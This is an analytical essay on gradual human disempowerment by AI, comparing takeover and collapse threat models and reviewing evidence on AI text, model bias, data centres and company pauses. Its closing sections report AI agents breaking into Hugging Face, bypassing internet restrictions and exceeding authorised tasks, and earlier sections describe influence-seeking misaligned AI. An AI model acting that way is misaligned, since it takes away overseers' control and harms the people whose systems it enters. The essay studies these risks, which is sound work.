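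Culture has always needed human minds to pass it on, which limited the spread of beliefs that ruined everyone who held them. AI weakens this limit. A company might test thousands of versions of an AI companion and keep the ones people talk to longest. Some of these could make users less interested in seeing their friends, although nobody at the company wanted that. Users would pick up the companion's tastes and opinions, and the next version would learn from their conversations. Eventually many people might hear about politics mainly from their companions, so a campaign to restrict AI companions would have to reach them through the companions.

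A state funded by income tax has good reason to pay for schools and clinics, because it needs healthy and educated workers. A general strike would also deprive it of revenue it needs. Suppose AI takes over most jobs and the government taxes a dozen AI companies instead. Software replaces tax inspectors, and then police officers and soldiers. A strike no longer costs the government much revenue, and fewer people are in a position to disobey its orders. In the next budget crisis, it cuts school funding rather than risk driving away an AI company. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and depend less on their citizens' taxes.

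People who lose out in one system usually seek help from another. Workers whose wages fall can vote for higher taxes on profits, and citizens with a bad government can organise against it. The spillover premise is that these remedies weaken together. By the time the former claims handlers want a tax on AI, the companies can afford more lobbyists, the government depends on those companies for revenue, and many voters get their news from AI.

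### Replacement and entrenchment

Only some of these premises concern entrenchment in the strict sense, in which a process changes its environment in its own favour and the change outlasts its original cause. The premise about dependence describes the starting point, and those about substitution and incentives concern only replacement. For example, if an insurer replaces its claims handlers with AI but would rehire them if the AI doubled in price, the AI isn't entrenched.

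AI's replacement of people can become entrenched when people lose the ability to do the work. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) describes a sequence in which people delegate decisions because AI is more efficient, lose the skills they no longer use, and then can't take the decisions back. The spillover claim also implies entrenchment, because it holds that AI changes laws, public finances and opinion in ways that favour more AI, and the irreversibility claim adds that the loss of influence would last.

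However, people could lose influence permanently without any entrenchment if AI stayed cheaper than human labour forever. A worldwide ban on AI would then return people to work, because only the price difference had kept them out. With entrenchment, medical schools might have closed and only AI might be able to run the food supply, so the same ban would cause a famine.

The argument describes a loss that is harder to reverse than ordinary lock-in, because people who have lost influence over their government have also lost the means they would use to get it back. Typists locked into a keyboard layout, by contrast, are as free as they ever were to act on a decision to switch. This difference is the main reason to take seriously the claim in *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of the paper, that the loss could be "effectively irreversible".

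### Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh

Christiano told a similar story in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. In the first part, AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that people can measure, and these crowd out goals they can't measure. For example, it is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, so the statistics improve while people understand less and less of what produces them. In the second part, training accidentally produces AI systems that seek influence. A war or natural disaster then sets off a series of failures from which people can't recover.

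Both parts involve misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from what its designers intended. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch attributes this loss of influence to the structure of competition. His 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* introduces "robust agent-agnostic processes", which lead to much the same result whichever agents carry them out. In his main example, companies automate their own management, trade mostly with one another, and become too fast and complicated for anyone to steer. If one chief executive insists on keeping human managers, investors move their money to a competitor. The companies eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

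*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts decisive risk with accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. For instance, fake videos might destroy trust in the news while AI-assisted hackers weaken the banks and layoffs strain public budgets. A power cut that the country would once have handled might then start a bank run, and nobody would believe the government's reassurances.

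Gradual disempowerment could happen without a trigger or a collapse. The electricity could stay on and output could keep growing while people had less and less say in what the output was for. Kasirzadeh's argument gives reason to watch for fragility, for example by testing how long a bank could operate without its computers. A society on the path that Kulveit and colleagues describe might pass every test of that kind, so their account calls for different warning signs.

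Whether AI risk is decisive or accumulative is also a separate question from whether AI progress is sudden or smooth. AI could improve steadily for decades and then do something decisive once it is capable enough.

### Landry and Ellen on self-sufficient machinery

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen make a stronger claim, which they call substrate-needs convergence. They argue that machinery able to produce and maintain all its own parts would eventually make Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals it started with. Their reasoning has four steps:

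1. The machinery's parts and programs vary, and some of them affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply.
2. Those parts and programs become more common, even if no machine intends this.
3. The conditions that suit machines differ from the ones people need. (Dry air with little oxygen, for example, would slow corrosion and suffocate us.)
4. A control system can detect and correct only some of the machinery's effects on the world, whereas selection can act on all of them. Control therefore fails in the end.

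The fourth step is the least convincing. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without tracking every molecule of air. To keep people alive, a control system would likewise need to hold a limited number of quantities, such as oxygen and temperature, within a safe range. It wouldn't have to predict everything the machinery did. Its success seems to depend on the machinery and the controls, and Landry and Ellen haven't shown that such a system must fail.

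Critics suggest that engineers could use many independent safeguards, so that harm would occur only if all of them failed at once. Ellen replies that this works for aircraft because their designers know what conditions to expect. Learning machinery keeps changing how it works, so safeguards that people designed for an earlier version may no longer work.

Critics also point out that intelligent beings can forgo a profitable use of weaker ones for a very long time. Most Hindus in India still don't eat cows, for example. Ellen answers that a few thousand years is short by evolutionary standards, and that cows need almost the same environment as we do, while machines would not.

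The doubt about whether niche construction generally benefits the constructor applies here too, and a change to the atmosphere is especially hard to select for. If one factory removed oxygen from the air, every other factory would benefit equally, so its designs wouldn't become more common than theirs. Machinery might well poison the air by accident, much as cyanobacteria filled it with oxygen. That would be a reason to regulate the machinery's emissions, but it wouldn't make human extinction inevitable.

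| Argument | What causes the loss | Does it need misaligned AI? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | No | Institutions keep working, but not for people |
| Christiano | AI pursues measurable or accidental goals | Yes | People lose their grip slowly, or in a crisis |
| Critch | Automated companies compete | No | Companies use up what people need to live |
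| Kasirzadeh | Many smaller harms weaken society | No | A shock causes a collapse |
| Landry and Ellen | Selection favours what suits machinery | No | Earth becomes uninhabitable for people |

### Do institutions serve people now?

Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want. Some critics think this is too generous. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. According to the US National Center for Education Statistics, the share of American adults with very low literacy rose from 19 percent in 2017 to 28 percent in 2023, mostly before AI systems could have had much effect.

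This evidence could mean that the danger is closer than the paper implies, because citizens who already struggle to correct their government will be even less able to do so once AI companies pay most of the taxes. But it also counts against the dependence premise. American employers and governments needed workers throughout those years, yet the workers' political preferences had little effect. If the need for labour protected people so poorly, losing that protection may matter less than the argument suggests.

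The paper replies that it doesn't claim institutions are just or fully satisfy people, only that they are aligned to some degree and that AI threatens this alignment. Even a government that ignores most polls has to keep the hospitals open and the workforce fed. This weaker premise survives the objection, but it makes the size of the eventual loss much harder to estimate.

### Would AI replace people in almost every role?

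Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and workers moved to others. AI may be different because it could learn those other tasks too. Economists often answer that people can earn a living even if AI is better at everything. They argue that as long as computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it is most valuable and leave other work to people.

This shows that people would have some work, but not that the work would pay enough to live on. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 pence, a human bookkeeper can't charge much more, and that wage could be too low to cover food.

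People could also keep paying for human company, sport or religious services because they want a human to provide them, even if a machine would be cheaper. Such jobs could employy many people, but their customers would need incomes too. Even if most of those incomes came from other human-only jobs, these workers would still have to buy food and electricity from the automated economy. The substitution premise is therefore plausible but not certain, and it doesn't have to hold for every occupation for the argument to work.

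### Ownership and votes

Critics of Kulveit and colleagues point out that shareholders can receive dividends while knowing almost nothing about how their company works, and see no reason why this should change when AI runs the company. AI would make the owners enormously rich, and governments could tax them to support everyone else. Voters would presumably insist on it. If people were going hungry while the government spent everything on more AI, a politician who promised to reverse this should win easily.

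Critics of this argument think the likely danger is that a few people gain far too much power. They have asked for a concrete story in which shareholders, voters and corrupt politicians all lose out and only AI systems benefit, but they haven't received one that persuades them.

The usual reply is that ownership is a legal claim that courts and police have to enforce. If AI does most of the work in those institutions too, the owners rely on systems they can't check. Their claims would also have to survive an economy that changes much faster than today's. A stake that loses 1 percent a year to fees, dilution and new laws keeps about 37 percent of its original size after a century, while one that loses 10 percent a year keeps only about 0.003 percent.

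AI systems could also gain legal rights. If they could own property and vote, people would have to compete with them for property and political influence. In a reply to critics, one coauthor of the paper considers the absence of such rights the most important safeguard and expects it to fail first.

Existing examples don't settle the matter. Pensioners do little paid work, yet many governments treat them well, partly because they vote. But their societies still depend on their children and grandchildren. Norway has remained a democracy since finding a large oil field in 1969, but it had adopted universal suffrage by 1913, and its government still needs Norwegian workers. These cases suggest that strong democratic institutions can survive when a government depends less on its citizens, and that it would help to have those institutions in place beforehand.

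The objection makes a persuasive case that extreme inequality would probably come first, since it requires fewer unusual developments than a world in which nobody benefits. But that inequality would still be bad for people who own no shares, and the owners' position could erode later.

### Could AI advisers prevent it?

If AI systems are aligned, people can ask them what is going to happen. An honest system would warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI delegates that could represent people's interests and keep up with other AI systems.

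People want incompatible things. Someone may want to keep their influence over the next 50 years and also want a cheaper, more convenient life this week. An adviser can honestly emphasise either wish, and the client's choice may depend on which one the adviser emphasises. A client may also prefer not to hear criticism of a cherished belief. An AI that respects all these wishes could still let its user gradually end up in a bad position. Overriding them would be wiser, but the AI would then be steering the person it was supposed to serve.

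Christiano's work on the "strategy-stealing assumption" is more optimistic. He argues that people with aligned AI could copy any strategy that a rival AI used to gain influence, and so keep roughly their initial share. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1 percent of the world's resources and uses all of it to gain long-term influence, while people use only a tenth of their 99 percent that way. The AI then accounts for 1 unit out of 10.9, so people suffer a large but one-time loss as the AI's share of influence rises from 1 percent to about 9 percent.

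People who ignore good advice would similarly lose influence to those who follow it. If only one person in a hundred followed it, humanity might keep a hundredth of the influence it could have had, but it wouldn't lose everything.

This reasoning works only if people can copy their rivals. An AI company can reinvest all its income, while a person has to spend some on food and rent. If competition keeps rewarding those who consume least, people fall further behind every year. Advisers would help most with harms that people would reject once they understood them, such as the companion that discourages friendships, and less with competitive pressures that everybody already understands.

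### Could governments regulate the competition?

Governments have stopped profitable practices before. A nineteenth-century factory owner who alone refused to employ children would have lost business to competitors, but child labor laws eventually applied to all of them. A government could similarly require human managers, restrict what AI may own, or tax AI revenue and use the money to support human work. Kulveit and colleagues discuss such policies, as well as ways to measure how much influence people still have.

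Such rules cost money, and a country that adopts them alone may lose companies to its neighbours. If one country taxes AI profits at 50 percent and its neighbour taxes them at 10 percent, companies will build many data centres across the border. Governments would need an agreement that covered most of the world's computing power. Military competition would make that agreement harder to reach, since few generals would accept making decisions more slowly than their enemies.

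Child labour laws worked partly because adults with political power supported them and because employing children didn't give factories control of the courts. If the spillover premise is right, AI companies will become better able to block regulation as they grow, so rules that voters could pass fairly easily now might be impossible to pass in 20 years. This is a good reason to act early, but it also means that the incentive premise, that competition leads to replacement, holds only where nobody has successfully limited competition.

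### Does the conclusion need misaligned AI?

The most serious dispute is whether aligned AI would be enough to prevent humans from gradually losing influence. Some critics doubt that people could slowly lose control if each AI system could be made to do what its designers intended at little extra cost. They worry much more about people using obedient AI to seize power. Christiano made a similar objection to Critch's argument.

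Aligning each AI system individually may not be enough. For example, two companies might each earn £10 million a year with human staff. If only one automates, it earns £14 million and the other earns £4 million. If both automate, a price war leaves each with £8 million. An honest AI adviser will recommend automation to either company, because automating raises its earnings from £10 million to £14 million if the other keeps its staff, and from £4 million to £8 million if the other automates. Both companies follow this good advice, and each ends up earning £2 million a year less than before, while their staff lose their jobs.

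But two capable advisers could foresee this. They might draft an agreement to keep the human staff and monitor compliance at very little cost. The companies would need permission from the competition authorities, and a third company might refuse to sign. The outcome depends on whether AI improves companies' ability to make such agreements faster than it intensifies competition. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect fiercer competition, but they don't show that agreements will fail to keep pace. Aligned AI would therefore make gradual disempowerment less likely without ruling it out.

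*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a forum essay, makes far more generous assumptions: superintelligent AI is fairly kind, defences stop any system from running out of control, and Earth begins as a protected zone. Its author still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out 10 to 80 years later, unless someone first built permanent and extremely reliable safeguards.

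The reason is selection among AI systems. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least one lineage will probably try to grab as much as it can. Its descendants will have more resources than their restrained competitors. Once no unclaimed matter is left in the solar system, the protected planet becomes tempting. The author compares this to playing *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. The author tried hard to leave the native creatures alone, but the only convenient oil was under one of their colonies.

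According to the essay, kind AI systems could solve this problem by agreeing to prevent such a competition. They would have to do so early, because fast digital minds might experience hundreds or thousands of subjective years in a single year. One reader suggests that defenders might be able to hold a region of space against any attacker, in which case people would keep their own part of the universe but lose the rest. Another reader doubts that anyone can plan permanent safeguards now, and compares the attempt to looking at a steam engine in 1712 and trying to prepare for nuclear weapons and Twitter.

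The essay's conclusion holds only if competition continues for decades with no authority able to restrain it, and attackers eventually overcome every defence. The essay is useful mainly because it separates whether a takeoff goes well at first from whether the good outcome lasts, two questions that people often combine. A gentle takeoff could go well for 20 years and still leave nobody able to keep the arrangement in place.

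### Would it be bad?

In a comment under Kulveit's (2025) forum post on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Matthew Barnett asks whether a peaceful loss of human power could be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy lost influence because of the Industrial Revolution, and few people now regret that loss.

The comparison is limited because aristocrats lost power to other people, who needed the same food and air and had similar ideas of a good life. Former aristocrats could also get jobs. If AI systems have experiences and interests of their own, their gains might matter morally, but nobody yet knows whether they do. Barnett's objection also doesn't dispute the prediction, since someone could accept all five premises and welcome the result.

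### What if a jump comes first?

Gradual disempowerment takes time. Courts change their precedents slowly, and a generation has to grow up with AI companions before people forget how to live without them. If a small team built a superintelligence within a few years, as Byrnes thinks possible, that system could determine the future while most people still had their jobs and votes. The argument's premises might all be true, but gradual disempowerment wouldn't have had time to happen.

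The slower process could still affect how such a jump turned out. One of the paper's authors says they are interested in gradual disempowerment in good part because it affects the risk of an AI takeover. If a government had already handed its power grid, payments and police to AI, a hostile system would have much more that it could use, and fewer people would know how to switch it off.

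## Evidence that AI use changes its surroundings in AI's favour

Gradual disempowerment would take decades to complete, but if it has begun, there should already be signs of it. Evidence on the three conditions for self-entrenchment (change, advantage and persistence) comes from four areas: text and judgement, work, money and infrastructure, and competition and politics. Most of it concerns change, and very little concerns persistence.

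### AI text on the web and in science

The public web is the largest source of training text for language models, so AI text published there reaches later models as well as human readers. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web between January 2019 and August 2026. They used pages from before 2022, when there was almost no AI text, to estimate how often their detection software raised false alarms. After correcting for detection errors, they estimated that 24 percent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

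Obscure sites account for most of this growth. Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 27.5 percent of pages on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages, and on 11.6 percent of pages on the most connected sites, such as the Internet Archive. If people mostly visit well-connected sites, AI text makes up a smaller share of what they read than of the web overall.

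Scientists have taken up AI quickly. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched 1.2 million open-access biomedical papers for words that had suddenly become more common by 2024. They projected each word's earlier trend forward to estimate how often it would have appeared without AI. In December 2025, for example, 50 percent of abstracts contained the word "these", compared with an expected 33 percent. AI could add the word only to the 67 percent of abstracts that would otherwise have lacked it, so to add it to 17 percent of all abstracts, AI must have worked on at least a quarter of all abstracts. Using a larger set of words, they estimated that 89 percent of full papers showed signs of AI help somewhere in the text.

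The estimate for 2025 as a whole was 37 percent in mainly English-speaking countries and 72 percent elsewhere, which fits the common use of AI to help people write in a foreign language. An author who uses AI this way could stop at any time, because the papers they had already published wouldn't give them any reason to use AI for the next one.

### Words that spread and words that fade

A deeper change would be in how people use language without AI's help. Unscripted speech is a good place to look for it, because nobody can paste AI's words into a conversation. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024). They compared each word that ChatGPT overuses with a set of other words whose popularity had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

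In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44 percent above its comparison 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most strongly, 28 became more common, although the evidence was clear for only 13. "Underscore" became less common in these podcasts, even though the share of biomedical papers using it rose from about 3 percent in 2022 to nearly 30 percent in 2025, according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025). A word can apparently spread in writing without spreading in everyday speech.

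"Delve" is the best test of persistence because newer models use it less. Its popularity in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15 percent below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35 percent below in a sample covering all subjects. The fall began around the time OpenAI made GPT-4o free, and as more people recognised the word as a sign of AI writing. People may have stopped saying "delve" because AI used it less, or they may have resisted AI's influence by avoiding it, but neither explanation fits an entrenched habit.

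Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", have remained more common. People may still be picking them up from AI, though, so this doesn't show that they would last without it. Thelwall (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, similarly found that some AI-associated terms in 1.25 million journal articles became less common between 2024 and 2025, while others kept spreading.

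Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then did unrelated puzzles for three minutes and described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. The effect outlasted the conversation, but three minutes is much shorter than the months over which "delve" faded.

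Even a permanent change in vocabulary wouldn't favour AI by itself, since people who say "meticulous" don't need AI any more than people who say "careful". Something would have to reward AI-style writing, and AI systems that judge what people write could do that.

### Models that prefer AI-written text

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour items described by a language model. They collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. Each model then chose between a human-written and an AI-written description of the same item. The researchers showed every pair in both orders because some models tend to pick the first option.

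A preference for AI text might just mean that AI writes better descriptions. To check this, Laurito and colleagues asked human research assistants to choose between descriptions without telling them which ones AI had written.

| Author of the AI text | Item | People chose the AI text | Models chose the AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Product | 36% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | Scientific paper | 61% | 78% |
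| GPT-4 | Film | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | Product | 29% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5 | Scientific paper | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-3.5 | Film | 57% | 56% |

The models favoured AI text more than people did in five of the six comparisons, and the gap was by far the largest for products. The human evidence is weak because it comes from only 13 assistants, with six judging each type of item. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so current ones may behave differently.

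Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed the 21,828 valid choices and found no clear sign that each model particularly favours its own writing. Models chose their own text only about 2 percentage points more often than each text's general appeal and each judge's general leaning would predict, which could easily be chance. The data would almost certainly have revealed a 5-point difference. This makes the models' shared preference for model-written text more important for entrenchment, because a human writer who loses out with one company's model can't avoid the disadvantage by switching to another's.

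In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a published reply to the original study, Yu (2025) objects that the models may be responding to style rather than recognising AI authorship. If so, a person who learned to write in that style would do equally well. AI would still have an advantage in practice as long as it was the cheapest way to produce that style.

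This preference could spread AI use. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, one with a description written by GPT-4 and the other with one written by a human. People choose GPT-4's version 36 percent of the time, and AI shopping assistants choose it 89 percent of the time. If every buyer chooses for themselves, the human-written version gets 64 percent of sales. But once just over 26 percent of buyers let an assistant choose, GPT-4's version sells better, even though most buyers still choose for themselves and usually prefer the human-written one. The other seller then has a good reason to use AI too.

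This advantage would disappear as soon as people stopped using the assistants. It could last longer only if human copywriters had left the trade by then, which a choice experiment can't measure.

### AI that recommends AI

Models also seem to favour AI when giving advice. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models what to study, which career to choose, what kind of company to start and where to invest. None of the 100 prompts mentioned AI, but 75 percent of the lists of five recommendations included it, usually at the top. AI appeared in almost every list about study or start-ups, 61 percent of those about careers and 41 percent of those about investments.

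This may have been good advice, since nobody knows how often AI should appear in such a list. The researchers therefore tested the models on salaries, which they could check against US government records. The models overestimated pay by 11 percent for AI jobs and 3.5 percent for closely matched jobs outside AI. Replacing an ordinary job title with an AI one, with every other detail unchanged, raised the predicted salary by about 10 percent, although AI jobs in the matched pairs actually paid only 2.7 percent more.

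If people follow this advice, more of them will study AI, work on it and fund it, but Trabelsi and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone follows it. A student might ignore a chatbot's advice, just as a student already interested in AI might ignore a parent who recommends law.

### Beliefs that return to their source

AI could also strengthen beliefs that it first learned from its users. Suppose Maria tells a chatbot that the local school is failing. The chatbot learns from its users' opinions, including hers, and later tells her the same thing. She takes this as independent confirmation, so she counts her original evidence again and becomes more certain. The chatbot then learns from her greater certainty.

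Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, express this loop in a mathematical model with one AI and a group of users who don't talk to one another. The outcome depends on the product

number of users × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is the weight that the AI gives to each user's opinion and λ₂ is the weight that each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's opinion as much as one's own. If the product is above 1, confidence compounds in each round, whereas new evidence arrives at a steady rate and can't keep up. The group then becomes certain of something false. If the product is below 1, the group eventually finds the truth. With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to lock in a false belief.

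That is harder to reach than it may sound, because the weight of each user normally shrinks as the number of users grows. If an AI averages the opinions of 100 people, λ₁ is 0.01 and the product equals λ₂. The group then gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI knowledge that doesn't come from users, could pull the group back towards the truth.

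They next simulated a group of 100 people, with a small language model playing each person. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, which was played by the same model and had learned its views from them. On all four topics, the group ended up close to one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can work among copies of a model that follow instructions to trust an authority. It left out the new evidence that real people also encounter.

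The real-world data cover 167,062 people who used ChatGPT through another website over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the moral, political and religious ideas in their messages were. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards on all three dates when the site switched to a newer version. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, all six measures of variety showed a decline after new versions arrived, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

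The researchers treat this as early evidence, and they aren't sure why the drops happened. A new version might steer conversations towards fewer topics because it answers differently, without having learned from users' earlier opinions. Even if AI does lock in beliefs, only beliefs that favour its use would entrench AI itself.

### Model collapse, a loop that undermines itself

AI text could also make the web a worse source of training data. Model collapse is the decline in quality that can occur when developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare bird, and a developer trains a model on a thousand texts chosen at random. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions the bird. If none does, and each later model is trained only on the previous model's output, the later models won't learn about the bird either. Over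 many rounds, more unusual material disappears, and errors build up in what remains.

Collapse is inevitable if models train only on AI-generated data, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026). But developers can keep the human data they already have. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on a collection of children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. When the researchers replaced the earlier stories with the new ones, later models made more and more errors and eventually produced nonsense words. When they added the new stories to the earlier ones instead, the error stayed the same or fell.

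They explain the difference with a much simpler statistical model. The table shows its error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Models trained in sequence | New data replaces old | Data grows, but all of it comes from the latest model | New data joins the original data (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

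In the last column, round n adds at most 1/n² to the error, so the total never exceeds about 1.64. The original data keeps the error down, since the middle column shows that having more data isn't enough.

The remedy worked less well for images of faces. The error still rose slowly when the researchers kept the original photographs, and later models stopped producing details such as glasses. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) describes a continuing dispute about whether accumulating data prevents collapse or only delays it. It also cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data.

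Model collapse therefore works against entrenchment, but probably only weakly for now. About three quarters of web pages still contain no detectable AI text, and developers can still train on snapshots of the web from before 2022. Those snapshots don't cover later events, so new human writing will become more valuable as AI text spreads. Collapse would also affect AI's future abilities more than its present use. For example, a hospital that already depends on a model would still depend on it if later models were no better.

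### Code and jobs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude accounted for more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025.

That share, combined with the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer since 2024, suggests that AI has added to human coding more than it has replaced it. If people write up to a fifth of the code, each engineer could still be writing as much as 1.6 times what they wrote in 2024, so they may well have kept their skills. But for every line an engineer added in 2024, the company now gets more than six lines from Claude. Without Claude, the engineers would have to maintain a great deal of code that none of them wrote. That could make it much harder to stop using Claude, although Anthropic's figures don't show how well its engineers understand the code.

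Much AI-written code may not matter enough to create dependence, since a company can easily abandon code that never reached its customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't rise to match.

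A change in hiring would be harder to undo. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. If the gap lasts, fewer people will have ten years' experience in these jobs in 2036, and employers won't be able to make up the shortage quickly. But the gap alone doesn't prove that AI caused it, and some of these young people may be learning similar skills elsewhere.

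Outside the technology industry, the change has been slow. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) discusses Census figures showing that the share of US firms using AI rose from about 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, the share would take almost five more years to reach half. Most firms can still find suppliers, staff and customers who don't depend on AI, which makes it easier for any one firm to stop using it.

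McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. A firm that sees no gain has little reason to keep paying for AI, unless it expects gains later or has already reorganised around it.

Reorganising a company around AI slows adoption at first, then makes it harder to reverse. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* points out that companies must redesign their workflows before AI can transform daily life. An insurer might spend two years changing its forms, software and staff roles to suit AI, and would then need another redesign to go back. The share of firms that use AI doesn't measure how much they depend on it, because a firm that uses a chatbot for marketing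 emails counts the same as one that couldn't process a claim without AI.

### Data centres and power

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77 percent more than in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*, 2026). Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion (Fortune, *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, July 2026). Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion (SiliconANGLE, *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, July 2026). Some of this money goes to things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

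The money already spent is a sunk cost, but the equipment it bought is cheap to keep using. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, and its chips last five years. Ignoring interest, the owner needs revenue of at least $3 billion a year to justify building it. Once it is built, running it is worthwhile if revenue exceeds $1 billion a year. If revenue turns out to be $2 billion, the owner will lose money on the investment but keep the machines on, and may cut prices to attract customers. AI then stays cheap even though the investment did not earn the expected profits.

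This effect weakens when the chips wear out. If new chips cost $7 billion and the owner can reuse the building and power supply, replacing the chips requires revenue of $2.4 billion a year. The owner would let the data centre close at $2 billion but replace the chips at $2.5 billion, even though nobody would build a new data centre for that revenue. The building and power supply create some lasting advantage, but much less than the original $10 billion might suggest.

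Power commitments can last longer. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor that its owner plans to restart at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. But a power station doesn't favour AI specifically, because homes and factories could use the electricity instead. The closest precedent may be the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. Many of the companies that laid fibre-optic cables went bankrupt, but the cables remained and made the internet cheaper for years.

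Rapid construction can also create obstacles to further construction. Data centres compete for memory chips, which have been in short supply, and a pause on grid approvals in Texas has held up new connections. These obstacles slow AI's growth but don't make AI easier to remove, because a company that can't get more chips has more reason to keep using the ones it has.

### Promises, pauses and politics

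In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). This fits the entrenchment account well, because competition among AI companies weakened a rule that could have slowed AI, without any company needing to want fewer safeguards. Since the pledge was Anthropic's own, the company could restore it at any time, but the competition that led to the change is not easy to reverse.

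Six months later, both leading companies did pause some work. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer delay, until 28 August, to its largest planned training run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity tests and suspended riskier forms of training for several weeks.

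OpenAI stopped work again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the pause covered training, testing and tool use for the company's most capable models. OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

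These events are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible, because OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue while its rivals kept working. They are much weaker evidence that anyone could withdraw AI that is already in use, since no hospital or bank has reorganised its work around a model that is still being trained. They were also temporary. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra within a week of resuming its largest run, and apart from any experience it may have gained, the August pause did nothing to make another one easier.

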